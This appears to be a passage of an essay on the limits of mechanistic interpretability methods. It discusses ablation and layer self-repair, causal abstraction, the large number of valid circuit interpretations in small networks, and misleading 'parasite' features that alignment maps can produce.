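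The matching condition would not catch this, because it applies to one component's activity at a time. We could extend it to the state of the whole network, but a strict version would forbid too much, since researchers often intervene to separate things that normally go together. It seems more reasonable to check whether the network ever enters the altered state without intervention, and to be more cautious about the result if it doesn't.

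### Later layers that make up the loss

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with what it had produced on 15 other prompts. (MLP layers work on each token separately.)

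They measured a layer's importance in two ways. Its *direct effect* is how much its output adds to the score of the model's top-scoring next word, with everything else held fixed. Its *total effect* is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated and the outputs of later layers are allowed to change. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be at least as large, since losing one layer could disrupt others.

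Later layers compensated in two ways. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more, as when layer 20 grew in importance after the researchers ablated attention layer 18. Some late MLPs that normally lower the preferred word's score also lowered it less. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle of the network. The compensation tracked the size of a layer's direct effect most closely at attention layer 23, where the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation.

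The attention response is like a second kidney taking over when the first is removed, but the MLP response is different. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attention layer adds 10 to a word's score and a later MLP subtracts 7. If we ablate the attention layer and the MLP then subtracts nothing, the score falls by only 3. That is also the layer's net contribution in the intact network, so the ablation has not underestimated it. If another layer had instead compensated by adding 7, the score would again fall by 3, although the ablated layer had been contributing the full 10. Ablation alone cannot distinguish these cases. At layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

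Because the repair was incomplete, ablation still gave some evidence of a component's importance. But McGrath and colleagues warn that a small effect does not show that a component is unimportant, and that the network may be especially likely to repair the loss of important components. Craver and colleagues can accept this, because they never treated an inhibition experiment that found no effect as proof of irrelevance.

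It is unclear why networks compensate for ablated layers, since nobody ablates their layers in ordinary use. Earlier researchers had found backup attention heads in the language model GPT-2 Small and suspected that the cause was *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as the general cause because their model had been trained without dropout. They conjecture that training may occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can compensate for the damage.

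More recent work has found something similar in undamaged networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. If the two contributions are equally large, the second then cancels a fifth of the first.

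When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Some apparent repair after an ablation may therefore be a normal correction that no longer has anything to correct. This probably doesn't explain all of the repair, because they did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where the earlier researchers had found backup heads.

### Testing a whole organisation

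Testing components one at a time doesn't show how they work together. *Causal abstraction* tests a complete proposal about how they do. Researchers write down a simple algorithm and say which parts of the network correspond to each of its variables. They then check whether changing those parts has the effect the algorithm predicts.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes four numbers. The proposed algorithm has a variable B₁ for whether the first two numbers are equal and a variable B₂ for whether the last two are equal. It outputs "yes" if B₁ and B₂ have the same value. In the network, two hidden units correspond to B₁ and two others to B₂.

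On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the output is "no". On 1, 0, 0, 0, only the second pair is equal, so the output is also "no". We then rerun the first input, replacing the values of the two units for B₁ with those from the second run. According to the algorithm, neither pair now counts as equal, so the output should be "yes", and it is. Since neither input gives "yes" without the swap, this is better evidence about the organisation than an ablation that only makes the answer wrong.

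More formally, let L be the network and H the algorithm. Let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Then H is an abstraction of L if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

In other words, intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it. In practice, researchers try many swaps and report the percentage that give the predicted output, called the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

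Networks often spread a variable over many units, so *distributed alignment search* learns an *alignment map*, which describes a layer's activations in new coordinates. Researchers swap some of these coordinates between runs and convert the result back into activations. The original method allowed only maps that rotate the activations.

According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026), even perfect agreement under interventions does not necessarily show where a network represents each variable. Stricter definitions therefore assign each variable a separate part of the network.

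### 45,543 interpretations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed the same function as the six-weight network: it fired when exactly one input was on.

They cut every possible circuit out of this network and ran each one separately, and 85 reproduced the function perfectly. They then tried to interpret the units in each of those 85 circuits as logic gates and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network where swaps gave the predicted outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

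The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

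Some of this variety is probably due to redundancy. Suppose we add a second copy of High to the six-weight network, with a weight of −1 to the output. Removing either copy changes nothing, so Low and the first copy form a perfect circuit, as do Low and the second copy, and so do all three units. But the weights show that both copies act on the output whenever both inputs are on, so a circuit that can perform the task alone may omit units that help perform it in the full network.

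The restriction to logic gates may also inflate the count. A unit that adds the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we treat anything above 0 as "on", and an AND gate if we treat only 2 as "on". The unit is better described as adding its inputs, but Méloux and colleagues considered only interpretations with two values.

The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed the swapping test and included two different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues say we might not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict and control a network. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would be enough to give us one, and suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. They acknowledge that large language models might behave differently from their tiny networks, but think that anyone who expects the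 problem to disappear should explain why.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They argue that each network has a unique underlying explanation, and that a good explanation should match the network's activations at every layer as well as its outputs. This would exclude a circuit that gets the right answers by different steps. But an algorithm's variables are seldom activations, so we still have to choose how to translate between them, and this choice is one source of the multiple explanations.

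### Any algorithm in any network

Philosophers faced a similar problem in deciding when a physical system carries out a computation. One early suggestion was that it does so if we can map its states onto the computation's states while preserving the transitions between them. Critics argued that this was too easy to satisfy. Causal abstraction is more demanding because it also requires agreement under interventions. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that even this criterion is too easy to satisfy if we place no limits on the alignment map.

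They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different hidden states. Another is that, at every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it. Each hidden state then identifies the input it came from, so an unrestricted map can link every swapped state to whichever state produces the output that the algorithm predicts.

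The theorem covers only networks that can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also experimented on language models with random weights, which cannot do it at all. In these experiments, the task was to continue text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". With a flexible alignment map, they matched an algorithm for this task to the random models with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Linear maps came close to this only for a fully trained model.

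They also used the equality task from Geiger and colleagues' example. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network, which seemed to show where the variables were easiest to manipulate. With a flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. Even in an untrained network, the most flexible map they tried reached over 80% accuracy.

One good reply is that maps like these have memorised the answers. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names it had not seen in training, accuracy was low. They agree that generalisation should have a crucial role in such tests, and Geiger and colleagues also think we should judge mappings partly by how well they generalise. But the test sentences have to differ enough from the training sentences, because the same kind of map did well on new sentences when the names were familiar.

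Researchers could also allow only linear maps, which the theorem does not cover. But this assumes that networks encode variables linearly, which is one of the things researchers want to find out.

Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested a small language model for the absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The model does not follow this rule, but the researchers found a linear map that made it look as though the subject's gender controlled the verb.

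A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, g for gender and n for grammatical number, and the verb is plural when n is above 0, whatever the value of g. Singular subjects have n = −1, with g = −1 if they are masculine and g = 1 if they are feminine. If we instead describe the state using g and n − g, then copying g = 1 from the feminine run into the masculine run while holding n − g at its original value of 0 changes n to 1 and makes the verb plural. Gender seems to affect the verb only because our choice of coordinates tied n to g.

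The researchers found a more plausible parasite in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The proposed variable was whether to carry a one. For example, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A linear map reliably produced such changes. But when the researchers ablated the part of the model's activity that the map had identified, accuracy was still 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% when they ablated random parts of the same size.

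The supposed carry variable therefore passed the tests that resemble stimulation and recording, but barely passed the one that resembles inhibition, if at all. Combining all three experiments, as Craver and colleagues advise, would have helped. The result is still not conclusive because, as Sutter and colleagues point out, later layers might have compensated for the ablation. They also checked whether the direction that distinguishes the inputs is the same one that changes the output. The two directions could be aligned for real subject-verb agreement, but were at right angles for the parasites.

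Researchers disagree about how serious such cases are. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion, in which an intervention uses a direction that is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such an intervention is not necessarily unfaithful to the network and can still help predict and control its behaviour. Their reply is reasonable if the aim is control, but being able to steer the verb through gender does not make gender a component of the mechanism that normally chooses the verb.

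### If many mechanisms would do

Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued that very different physical systems can have the same kind of mental state, so psychological explanations should not depend on physical details. One could similarly argue that if many different circuits can produce a neural network's behaviour, perhaps none of them explains it, and mechanistic explanation is the wrong approach.

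One answer is that the explanation lies in organisation at a coarser level. The original six-weight network and the one with two copies of High have different parts, but in both, something detects that at least one input is on, and something else blocks the output if both are. This description leaves out how many units do the blocking, but it still predicts that the output will fire with both inputs on if we disable all of them.

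Causal abstraction makes this answer somewhat more precise by requiring a coarser description to match the effects of interventions as well as the outputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes a similar approach, comparing different circuits through a simpler representation that they share.

But there may be no useful level of description at which two mechanisms are the same. Imagine a network with one hidden unit that fires when x₁ − x₂ exceeds 0.5 and another that fires when x₂ − x₁ does. The output fires if either hidden unit fires. For inputs of 0 and 1, this network behaves exactly like the six-weight one, but neither of its hidden units detects that both inputs are on. The only description coarse enough to fit both networks is "fires when exactly one input is on", which is the behaviour we wanted to explain. We can still explain the behaviour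 mechanistically, but we need a separate explanation for each network.

Méloux and colleagues found many descriptions that fit one network, which is also different from finding many mechanisms for one behaviour. If two descriptions predict different results for some intervention, we can test them by carrying it out. If no intervention could separate them, they may be two ways of describing the same organisation. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions but, in their view, posit different underlying entities.

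Sometimes we can tell two mechanisms apart without looking inside the network. Williams and colleagues recommend looking at edge cases and patterns of breakdown, because different algorithms can fail in different ways. For example, if we set both inputs to 0.4, their sum is 0.8, so in the six-weight network Low fires, High doesn't, and the output fires. In the other network, the difference between the inputs is 0, so the output doesn't fire.
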